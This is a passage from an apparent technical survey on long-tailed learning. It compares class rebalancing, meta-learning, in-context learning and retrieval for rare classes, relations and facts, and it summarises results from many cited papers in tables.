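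In the ImageNet-LT comparison by Wang, Lassila and Ali, τ-norm greatly raised accuracy on few-shot classes but lowered it somewhat on many-shot ones. *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) lists results for the version that retrains the classifier. With a ResNet-50 network, this version reaches 58.8%, 44.0% and 26.1% accuracy on the many-, medium- and few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT. On iNaturalist 2018 it reaches 69.0%, 66.0% and 63.2%, so rare species there are only slightly harder to classify than common ones.

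Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The Devil is the Classifier*, ran the same kind of test on relations in text. They made FewRel-LT, a long-tailed version of FewRel with 50 relations and from about five to 500 training sentences per relation. They trained BERT on it with ordinary sampling, balanced sampling or a loss that gives rare relations more weight. They then froze each set of features and trained a new classifier on it in each of the three ways. Features from ordinary sampling worked best with every classifier, and a rebalanced classifier beat an ordinary one on every set of features.

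| Method | FewRel-LT, macro F1 | TACRED, micro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.1 | 65.2 |
| Balanced sampling | 71.6 | 65.7 |
| τ-norm | 72.9 | 67.3 |
| BBN | 73.2 | 67.5 |
| Attentive relation routing | 75.3 | 68.5 |

Yu and colleagues' own classifier, attentive relation routing, matches a sentence to the relations over several rounds. They report that it improves results on rare relations and, unlike re-sampling and re-weighting, does not worsen results on common ones. The gains from simple rebalancing are modest, and micro F1 on TACRED is a weak measure of performance on rare relations. They also did not test a meta-learner, so the experiment shows that a simple correction helps but not that it can replace meta-learning.

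Ordinary sampling does not always give the best features. In their earlier study of balanced sampling, Shi and colleagues found that retraining only the classifier worked best on CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT. On pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, which have almost no background, balanced sampling throughout training worked better and improved the features themselves.

Rebalancing can also fail. *Towards Realistic Low-resource Relation Extraction* (2022) tried several re-sampling and re-weighting methods on eight relation extraction datasets. With all the training data, the best of these methods raised the macro F1 of an ordinary fine-tuned language model on five datasets, by 0.6 to 2.1 points. On the other three, it made no difference or lowered the score by up to 2.2 points. With a tenth of the training data, it helped on seven of the eight.

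Object detectors can also transfer what they learn from head to tail classes without meta-learning. *SimLTD* (Tran, 2024) first trains a detector on 866 object classes with more than ten images each. It then adapts only the detector's final parts to 337 rarer classes, and finally trains the detector on a small sample of both groups. This method set a new record on LVIS, a long-tailed detection benchmark. Earlier methods of this kind had needed meta-learning or knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to copy another's outputs.

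### Ordinary training for new classes

A rebalanced classifier still has to train on the rare classes, whereas meta-learning is meant for classes that arrive later with a handful of examples. A simple extension of ordinary training can handle those classes too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, 2019) and Tian, Wang and colleagues (*Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, 2020) trained an ordinary classifier on all the training classes at once, then replaced its final layer with a simple new classifier fitted to each episode's support examples. This matched or beat methods designed for few-shot learning, although the original classifier had not been trained on few-shot tasks.

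One likely reason is that an ordinary classifier has to separate all its classes at every step. With 64 training classes there are 2,016 pairs to tell apart, whereas a 5-way episode has ten. Features that can separate so many pairs may well suit a new class too. This would also explain why Snell and colleagues got better 5-way results from training with 20 or 30 classes per episode. Raghu and colleagues found that MAML mostly reuses features on miniImageNet, which fits this explanation because an ordinary classifier can also learn reusable features.

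### Task diversity

Defenders of meta-learning have replied that the usual benchmarks require too little adaptation. If all the training tasks are nearly the same, one set of features suits them all and learning to adapt brings no benefit. *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021) uses a "diversity coefficient" to measure how much the tasks in a benchmark vary, and finds it to be zero for miniImageNet. On that benchmark, MAML and transfer learning had the same accuracy in a fair comparison, and their final layers were similar by four measures. The paper disputes Tian and colleagues' conclusion that a good embedding can be more effective than meta-learning, and conjectures that the two approaches will diverge as tasks become more diverse.

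To calculate the coefficient, researchers feed each task's data through a network pre-trained on ImageNet and measure how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. This gives a list of numbers describing the task. Tasks that depend on different weights have different lists, and the coefficient summarises how different the lists are across many tasks.

The result depends partly on the network used for the measurement. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023), by Miranda and colleagues, reports a coefficient of 0.167 for Omniglot with one network and 0.139 with a slightly deeper one, and the difference is well outside the margins of error. A coefficient of zero may therefore mean that the network fails to detect differences that exist between the tasks. *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning* (2025) summarises the 2023 paper as showing that a pre-trained model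 can outperform MAML in certain circumstances, which is a narrower claim than saying ordinary training is always better. It also points out that the 2023 paper tested only MAML, the simplest meta-learning algorithm.

If the diversity argument is right, a catalogue with thousands of varied classes should suit meta-learning better than miniImageNet does. But a varied set of training tasks can consist entirely of common classes, and the diversity coefficient doesn't measure how closely those tasks resemble tasks with rare classes.

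### TAIL

Woerner, Oh and Baumgartner (2026), in *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, trained a meta-learner called TAIL (Transformer-based Algorithm-Implicit Learner; the name is unrelated to the long tail) on a much wider range of tasks, including everyday photographs and medical scans. A frozen, pre-trained encoder turns each picture into features. TAIL joins the features of each support picture to a vector for its label, adds the query with a blank label, and processes the sequence with a transformer that predicts the missing label. No weights change at test time. Each training episode shuffles the positions of the features and chooses the label vectors at random, so TAIL cannot store fixed answers for particular labels.

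The table shows average 5-way accuracy over nine specialised datasets, including aircraft, birds, paintings and blood cells. All methods use the same encoder. A linear probe fits a simple classifier to the support examples, and ProtoHead assigns each query to the nearest prototype. Neither is meta-trained. SNAIL, GPICL and CAML are earlier meta-learners that also process the examples as a sequence.

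| Method | 1 example | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 57.8% | 72.2% |
| ProtoHead | 57.0% | 72.2% |
| GPICL | 55.6% | 67.9% |
| SNAIL | 60.7% | 69.6% |
| CAML | 63.3% | 73.2% |
| TAIL | 66.9% | 75.8% |

With five examples, the simple methods beat GPICL and SNAIL and come within about a point of CAML, much as the studies by Chen, Tian and their colleagues would suggest. TAIL does better than both simple methods, especially with one example, but it also trained on large labelled datasets that they never used. Comparing TAIL with an ordinary classifier trained on the same pictures would show how much of its lead comes from training on episodes rather than from the extra data.

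TAIL's lead over ProtoHead also shrinks on less familiar material. With one example, it is 13.2 points on everyday photographs and 9.9 on the specialised datasets. When Woerner and colleagues tested the same image-trained model on film reviews and music, with suitable encoders, the lead was 1.0 and 1.5 points. TAIL still works on reviews and music, where GPICL does no better than guessing, but ProtoHead, which just averages the examples, does nearly as well. On medical pictures, with one example, TAIL beat ProtoHead by 25 points for blood cells but was level with it for chest X-rays and eye scans.

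Woerner and colleagues argue that meta-learning helps more when the encoder is weaker. To test this, they replaced the encoder with a much smaller one at test time, without retraining TAIL. The table shows TAIL's lead, in percentage points, over each simple method.

| Test | Lead over linear probe, strong encoder | Lead over linear probe, weak encoder | Lead over ProtoHead, strong encoder | Lead over ProtoHead, weak encoder |
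|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, 1 example | 11.7 | 22.4 | 13.2 | 8.9 |
| Everyday photographs, 5 examples | 3.6 | 12.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Specialised datasets, 1 example | 9.1 | 13.0 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Specialised datasets, 5 examples | 3.6 | 11.9 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Their argument holds only against the linear probe. Against ProtoHead, TAIL's lead is smaller with the weak encoder in all four tests. The two simple methods perform about equally with the strong encoder, but the linear probe falls far behind ProtoHead with the weak one, which probably explains why TAIL's lead over the probe is larger there. TAIL still leads after a change of encoder that it never trained for, which is impressive. All these episodes are balanced, though, and none includes a comparison of common and rare classes.

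### Light fine-tuning of large models

On long-tailed image benchmarks, the best results now come from large pre-trained models with a small amount of ordinary training. LIFT+ freezes a pre-trained model such as CLIP and, without using episodes, trains small added modules and a classifier. On ImageNet-LT, it trains 0.62 million parameters, less than 1% of the model, for five passes through the data.

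The table compares ways of adapting the same CLIP model. "No training" means CLIP compares each picture with the class names. Shi and colleagues gave the other three methods the same starting classifier and corrections.

| Method | ImageNet-LT, many-shot | ImageNet-LT, medium-shot | ImageNet-LT, few-shot | Places-LT, many-shot | Places-LT, medium-shot | Places-LT, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
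| No training | 69.0% | 67.3% | 67.2% | 37.5% | 39.1% | 45.9% |
| Classifier only | 77.9% | 73.8% | 67.7% | 49.3% | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| Whole network | 81.3% | 72.8% | 51.9% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 35.0% |
| LIFT+ | 81.0% | 77.5% | 73.4% | 51.5% | 52.8% | 51.7% |

Fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights lowers its accuracy on few-shot classes to well below what it achieves without fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues found that this distorts the features of rare classes, so that the features of test images no longer match those of training images. Fine-tuning only a few weights mostly avoids the problem. The choice of weights hardly matters, since an arbitrary selection still gave 72.5% accuracy on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT.

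LIFT+ also depends on a correction for class size. During training, it adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to that class's score $z$:

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(z_j + \log P(j))}{\sum_k \exp(z_k + \log P(k))}$$

Here $j$ is the correct class and $P(k)$ is class $k$'s share of the training pictures. During training, the correction adds about 5.5 more to the score of a class with 1,280 pictures than to the score of a class with five. To classify the rare pictures correctly, the model has to raise the rare class's own score enough to overcome this difference. At test time nothing is added, so common classes lose this advantage. With an ordinary loss, LIFT+ reaches 86.0% on many-shot and 43.3% on few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT. With the correction, it reaches 81.0% and 73.4%. Most of the difference in accuracy between common and rare classes therefore comes from the classifier's bias,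 even in a strong pre-trained model.

On iNaturalist 2018, the correction makes LIFT+ most accurate on the rarest species instead of the most common. It scores 74.4% on many-shot species, 80.4% on medium-shot and 82.3% on few-shot, compared with 82.8%, 75.8% and 71.2% with an ordinary loss.

### Classes the model has already seen

These gains may not come from learning a class from a few examples. A class in ImageNet-LT is rare only because researchers removed most of its pictures, and CLIP was probably pre-trained on many similar ones. CLIP gets 67.2% on the few-shot classes with no training on ImageNet-LT, and LIFT+ adds 6.2 points.

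LIFT+'s classifier setup supports this objection. Each class starts with weights computed from a phrase containing its name, such as "a photo of a cat". In a step-by-step comparison, using names instead of random starting weights raised few-shot accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 61.6% to 71.4%, but many-shot accuracy only from 79.6% to 79.8%. The names helped rare classes by drawing on what CLIP had already learned about them. Starting from the average features of the training pictures helped rare classes less.

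Shi and colleagues report no ImageNet-LT results for a model pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, because the two datasets share classes. They also warn that overlap with ImageNet-21K raises scores on CIFAR-100-LT. In object detection, Tran notes that 997 classes of the LVIS benchmark also occur in ImageNet. Objects that are rare in LVIS can have many pictures in ImageNet, but a model learning to recognise a genuinely rare fish would not have these extra pictures.

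iNaturalist is a better test because CLIP cannot name most of its species. A larger version of CLIP scores only 4.9% on few-shot species with no training, and LIFT+ raises this to 86.5%. Earlier exposure to names and pictures cannot explain most of that increase by itself. But the low starting score shows only that CLIP fails to connect species with their names. It may still have seen many similar animals and plants and learned features that separate them, and the training set contains thousands of other species to learn from.

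Comparing LIFT+ with a similar network trained from scratch shows roughly how much the pre-training adds. LiVT, which uses the same type and size of vision transformer, reaches 41.0% on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT and 74.8% on those of iNaturalist. Without averaging several crops at test time, LIFT+ reaches 71.7% and 80.8%. LIFT+ therefore makes about half as many errors as LiVT on ImageNet-LT, where CLIP already recognises most of the classes, but only about a quarter fewer on iNaturalist, where it does not. This may be partly because iNaturalist has nearly four times as many training images, which leaves less for pre-training to add.

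## Language models and rare facts

A large language model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, given three film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and a fourth without a label, it will usually supply the right label. The model was originally trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text, without specially designed few-shot episodes.

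Ordinary text contains many small tasks all the same. An article about an obscure chemist might introduce her in the first paragraph and mention her in a dozen later sentences, which a model can predict better if it uses what it has just read. The next article introduces somebody else. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, describe pre-training as drawing $N$ tasks, generating a sequence of $T$ items from each, and minimising the average loss of a model $f$:

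$$L = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\left(f(x^{(n)}_{1:t-1}),\, x^{(n)}_t\right)$$

Everything before item $t$ acts as a support set and item $t$ as the query. This is the meta-learning objective, with a support set that grows by one item at a time. Unlike in miniImageNet or FewRel, each task appears as often as people write about it, so most tasks are rare.

### Training on many rare characters

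Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked which features of the training data lead a model to learn from examples in its input. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of handwritten characters from Omniglot. Each sequence had eight labelled characters, followed by a ninth for the model to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either remember the label or look for it among the examples.

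Words and names in text come in bursts, so a rare name that appears once in an article will probably appear again. To imitate this, the researchers made some sequences "bursty". In these, three of the eight examples belonged to the query's class and three to one other class, so that choosing the most frequent label would not work. The remaining sequences used characters drawn at random.

The models were then given two tests. The first used two new classes, labelled 0 and 1, with four examples of each, so memory was no help and random guessing would be right half the time. The second used a familiar character whose class did not appear among the examples, so the model had to rely on its memory, and random guessing would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

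Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning appeared only when the training data had both bursts and a large number of rare classes. It grew stronger, and memory for the labels grew weaker, as they raised the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the characters. Adding classes also made each class rarer, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of variety from that of rarity.

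Fixed labels can cause the memorisation problem, which made MAML fail on Omniglot with only 20 labels. With thousands of rarely seen characters, however, memorising every label takes a long time, and a model reduces its loss sooner by using the examples. The long tail therefore helps the model learn how to learn here, although it was an obstacle in most of the experiments on images and relations.

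All classes were equally common in those runs. In a further experiment, the researchers drew classes from a Zipf distribution, in which the class of rank $x$ has a probability proportional to $1/x^\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0$, the classes are equally common. At $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for words in natural languages, the ten most common of 12,800 classes make up about 29% of the draws, and the rarest comes up about once in 128,000 draws. At $\alpha = 3$, the three most common classes make up 97% of the draws.

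With $\alpha = 0$ the model learned from examples but remembered no labels, and with strong skew it remembered the common classes but lost the ability to learn from examples. At $\alpha = 1$ it did both well. Skew by itself therefore did not improve in-context learning. In-context learning came from having many rare classes, and the skew added a few common classes that the model could memorise.

At every level of skew, the models' memory was no better than chance for classes outside the ten most common. They could label a rare character only if the input included examples of it, as defenders of meta-learning would hope. But the new test characters were drawn at random from the same collection as the training characters, so the experiment does not show how the models would handle rare classes of a different kind. The type of network also mattered. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained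 on the same sequences, never did better than chance on new classes.

### Rare actions on video

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos*, tried these ideas on real data with a natural long tail. Their models described the action in short first-person video clips, such as "the camera wearer cuts a carrot". The researchers trained on the most frequent 80% of verb–noun pairs and tested on the rarest 20%. Unlike NELL-One and meta-iNat, this split directly tests transfer from common classes to rare ones.

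Descriptions of rare actions improved with more example clips in the prompt. Models trained on only the 100 most common actions benefited noticeably less from the examples, although their training set was the same size. Models trained on the 500 most common actions did almost as well with examples as those trained on all the common actions, and better without them. As in the experiment on characters, skew and the number of classes changed together.

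However, this test is easier than learning a rare class from scratch, because a rare action like "put bench" can combine a verb and a noun that are both familiar from other actions. The example clips share either the verb or the noun with the query, but never both, so the model gets no example of the rare action itself and has to combine what the clips show about the verb and the noun. Yu and colleagues also did not hold out any common actions for comparison in this test, so it does not show how much rarity reduces accuracy.

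### Whether the ability lasts

Chan and colleagues noticed that some models first used the examples and later relied on memory. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied this change in a small transformer trained on 12,800 character classes. At intervals during training, the researchers swapped the labels of the two example characters. The model followed the swapped labels early on, but later gave each character its label from training.

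In the later strategy, the model used the labels in the sequence as a list of possible answers and chose among them from memory. It picked the right label 98.7% of the time when that label was present, even beside the wrong character, but did little better than chance when the label was missing. On a standard few-shot test with familiar classes, this strategy could easily look like learning from the examples.

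In-context learning persisted when one of the example drawings was identical to the query, including in a larger, 12-layer network. Names in text usually repeat exactly, which may help preserve in-context learning in language models, but Singh and colleagues did not test this on text.

Rarity may also help models learn from examples in the prompt. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes a 2024 theory that a model first uses the examples because its memory of rare classes is poor, then switches to memory once it has seen a class often enough for memory to be more accurate. If the theory is right, the model should keep using examples longest for the classes that stay rare.

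*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that every new task is one of the training tasks and infers which one. The generalising predictor assumes that the task could be any from the wider distribution that the training tasks came from. In one setting, each task is an urn, and the goal is to predict the colour of the next ball drawn from it.

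Suppose that training included only two urns, one with 20% red balls and one with 40%. A new urn yields nine red balls in ten draws. The memorising predictor identifies this as the 40% urn and gives the next ball a 40% chance of being red. Its estimate can never rise above 40%, however many red balls follow. The generalising predictor, if it starts with all proportions equally likely, gives $(9+1)/(10+2)$, or 83%.

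With few training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor. With a moderate number, they generalised at first and memorised later, and with many, they often kept generalising. The time before they switched to memorising grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. This suggests that the variety of tasks in ordinary text protects the ability to generalise, although language models train for far longer than these small networks.

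Evidence from real language models is mixed. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether training checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, could find the label for the query's class among the examples in a prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model could do this by 630 billion tokens of training (67% accuracy) and still could at 3.9 trillion. The 1-billion-parameter model never learned to. Each test used only thirty prompts of each kind, so small differences between checkpoints mean little.

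*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found less stability in two other open models, OLMo3 and Apertus. It flipped the labels in eight text datasets, so that positive reviews, for example, were labelled "negative" in the prompt. During pre-training, the models switched back and forth between following the examples and relying on memorised patterns. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 generalised consistently better after 4.5 trillion tokens (words or word pieces) than after 4.9 trillion. In models of this size, the ability to follow the examples does not simply fade with more training, but it does not always get stronger either.

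### Tasks that were rare in pre-training

A language model may learn well from examples in general and still do worse on a task it has seldom met. Azizian and Hasan derived a bound on this cost. If $\pi(\theta^*)$ measures how common the true task $\theta^*$ was in pre-training, then after $T$ examples an ideal model's expected error in identifying the task is at most

$$\frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right)$$

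where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how they measure the error. The logarithm makes rarity surprisingly cheap. Treating $\pi$ as a probability, a task that made up one in a million of the pre-training tasks needs only three times as many examples as one that made up one in a hundred to bring the first term down to the same size. If the task had no chance of occurring, however, more examples need not bring the error down to zero, as with the urn that was 90% red.

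The bound applies to a model that has learned its pre-training distribution perfectly. A second result covers models trained on a finite number of tasks. When the distribution has a heavy tail, the guarantee for new tasks is weaker, so the model may need more training tasks. Azizian and Hasan tested both results on transformers that had to fit a line or predict a random process from examples. Training on a heavy-tailed distribution improved predictions for tasks far from the typical ones but worsened them for typical tasks. The advantage on distant tasks disappeared when there were few training tasks.

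These experiments test learning a rare task from examples, which is similar to learning a rare relation. But the tasks are numerical and vary smoothly, so a rare task differs from common ones only in the size of its parameters, whereas a rare relation between entities can be a different kind of relation from the common ones.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

Most research on language models and the long tail is about recalling rare facts, which is a different skill from learning rare relations. To recall where an obscure architect studied, a model must have stored the answer, but it has already learned the relation "educated at" because that relation is common. To learn a rare relation, a model must work out from a few examples what connects the pairs of entities, then apply it to new pairs. A model could be good at either skill and bad at the other.

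The best-known study of recall is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). For each question in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two large collections of general knowledge questions, the researchers estimated how many documents in the training data a model could have learned the answer from. They used a program to mark the people, places and other entities in 2.1 terabytes of text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

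The count is rough, since a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% with around 10,000. Each prompt included four other questions with their answers, but these showed only the format. The study therefore tested recall, even though the prompts were "few-shot" in the usual sense.

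To test whether models answer questions correctly because the training text contains relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. For the second run, they chose 100 questions from each band of document counts and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents. On questions that had had few, both models did badly and the difference was small. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence of causation for well-documented facts than for rare ones, on which the first model was already inaccurate. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which would have lowered its accuracy somewhat anyway.

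Collecting more text of the same kind seemed unlikely to help, because the same facts tended to be rare in every collection examined. When TriviaQA questions were ranked by their number of relevant documents, the rankings were similar across collections, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

They also extended the trend for BLOOM models of different sizes on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. If the trend held, matching people, or a strong system trained for the task, would take more than $10^{18}$ parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. (The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, $10^{15}$.)

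### What scale has changed

That forecast was based on changes in model size alone, and later models have not followed it. In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026) tested five open models from 2023 and 2024 on completing Wikidata triples, such as (Bruno Zevi, educated at, ?). They sorted 1,500 triples into three equal-sized groups by how often the two entities appear in the same Wikipedia sentence: fewer than 5 times, 5 to 19 times, and 20 or more. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the recorded one. RC-RAG and SELF-RAG are methods that search Wikipedia before answering.

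| Model | 20 or more | 5 to 19 | Fewer than 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 41.8% | 17.4% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0% | 28.0% | 11.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 57.2% | 38.4% | 16.2% |
| SELF-RAG | 60.8% | 52.6% | 43.0% |
| RC-RAG with Llama 2 13B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 54.4% |
| RC-RAG with Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 66.0% | 54.0% |
| RC-RAG with Mixtral 8x7B | 67.4% | 69.2% | 56.8% |

Without search, Llama 3.1 scores higher than Llama 2 on rare facts with five billion fewer parameters, so size alone does not determine recall. More training text may be one reason for the higher score. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that small language models of the same size understood rare words better after training on 100 million words instead of 10 million. Mixtral more than doubles Llama 2's score on rare facts, but it gains more percentage points on common facts, so the gap between common and rare facts grows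 from 35 points to 41.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation of why size helps with rare material. They proved that, in a simplified network, a feature's value to the model is its task's frequency multiplied by its importance to that task, and that a network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ most valuable. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the importance of each task's features falls in the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's fourth feature is worth 0.95/16, or 0.059, while the rare task's first is worth 0.05, so a network with room for four features learns nothing about the rare task.

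One experiment added two artificial tasks to the pre-training text of OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. One task was to compare two symbols according to a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were infrequent, and these models could apply what they had learned to pairs held back from training. In smaller models, updates from other text tended to erase what the model had learned from one example before it saw the next.

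This is closer to learning a rare relation than Kandpal's test is, because the model has to find a rule and apply it to new pairs. But it learns the rule in its weights and from many examples. Even at the lowest frequency, one example every ten steps, a 50,000-step run contains about 5,000 examples.

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review the research in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and conclude that scaling has improved average performance, but failures on infrequent, specialised and cultural knowledge persist.

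### What search has changed

A model that can look up a fact has less need to store it. Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, and accuracy on questions about rare facts rose dramatically. The models still improved at every level of rarity when given three paragraphs chosen by an ordinary keyword search, and they improved most on questions about rare facts. The search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph when the fact was rare.

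The same effect appears on Wikidata, where RC-RAG, the method Alam and colleagues propose, adds 40.6 points to Mixtral's score on rare facts and 10.2 on common ones, cutting the gap from 41 points to under 11. The choice of model also matters much less with RC-RAG. On a second set of 1,000 triples, drawn from MALT, a collection of mostly obscure entities, Llama 2 7B's score rises from 13.6% to 58.6%.

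RC-RAG searches using several wordings of the relation, such as "alma mater" for "educated at". GPT-4o mini, a separate language model, then summarises the ten best passages, and the model being tested answers from the summary. The alternative wordings contribute little on rare facts, since removing them from every stage lowers the score with a Mistral model only from 56.2% to 54.8%. Most of the improvement must come from the search and the summary. GPT-4o mini may account for much of it, and SELF-RAG was tested without a separate model of this kind.

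The paper calls its subject long-tail relations, but its twelve relations include place of birth, employer and spouse, and only the pairs of entities are rare. It tests whether a model can find and read a rare fact, without giving the model examples from which to learn a relation. Tests of language models on Few-Shot TACRED do provide examples, but relations such as a person's city of death are common in pre-training text. Similarly, CLIP's training data probably included many pictures of ImageNet-LT's rare classes.

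### What a correlation with frequency can hide

Models may score lower on rare facts for reasons other than rarity, such as harder questions. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with people who could read the relevant background text, and these people were most accurate on the rarest facts. GPT-Neo showed the same pattern when it was given the right paragraph. Questions about rare facts are therefore not harder to answer from a text, though the facts could still be harder to memorise or guess.

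Ambiguity can make common facts harder to retrieve, as well as rare ones. With RC-RAG, all three models in the table do slightly better on the middle band than on the most common facts, though SELF-RAG does worse. Alam and colleagues examined 20 queries from each of these bands. On average, 2.65 of the ten retrieved passages stated the relation in the middle band, compared with 1.9 in the most common. Well-known names often refer to several things. "Tete", for example, can be a song, a footballer or a rodent.

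Scores also depend on the labels. Wikidata records one form of each answer, so "Chevy Chase" counts as wrong if the record has "Chevy Chase, Maryland". Under a more lenient rule, Mixtral without search gains 3.8 points on common facts and 3.0 on rare ones, so strict matching does not explain its gap between the two. Some relations also have several right answers, but the data list only one.

The bands also contain different mixes of relations. Four relations, including "residence" and "educated at", had too few common pairs to fill their share of the top band, so the researchers added pairs from other relations. Part of the difference in results between bands could therefore reflect the mix of relations. The counts also come from Wikipedia, which the methods search, rather than from the models' training text, so a fact that is rare in one may be less rare in the other.
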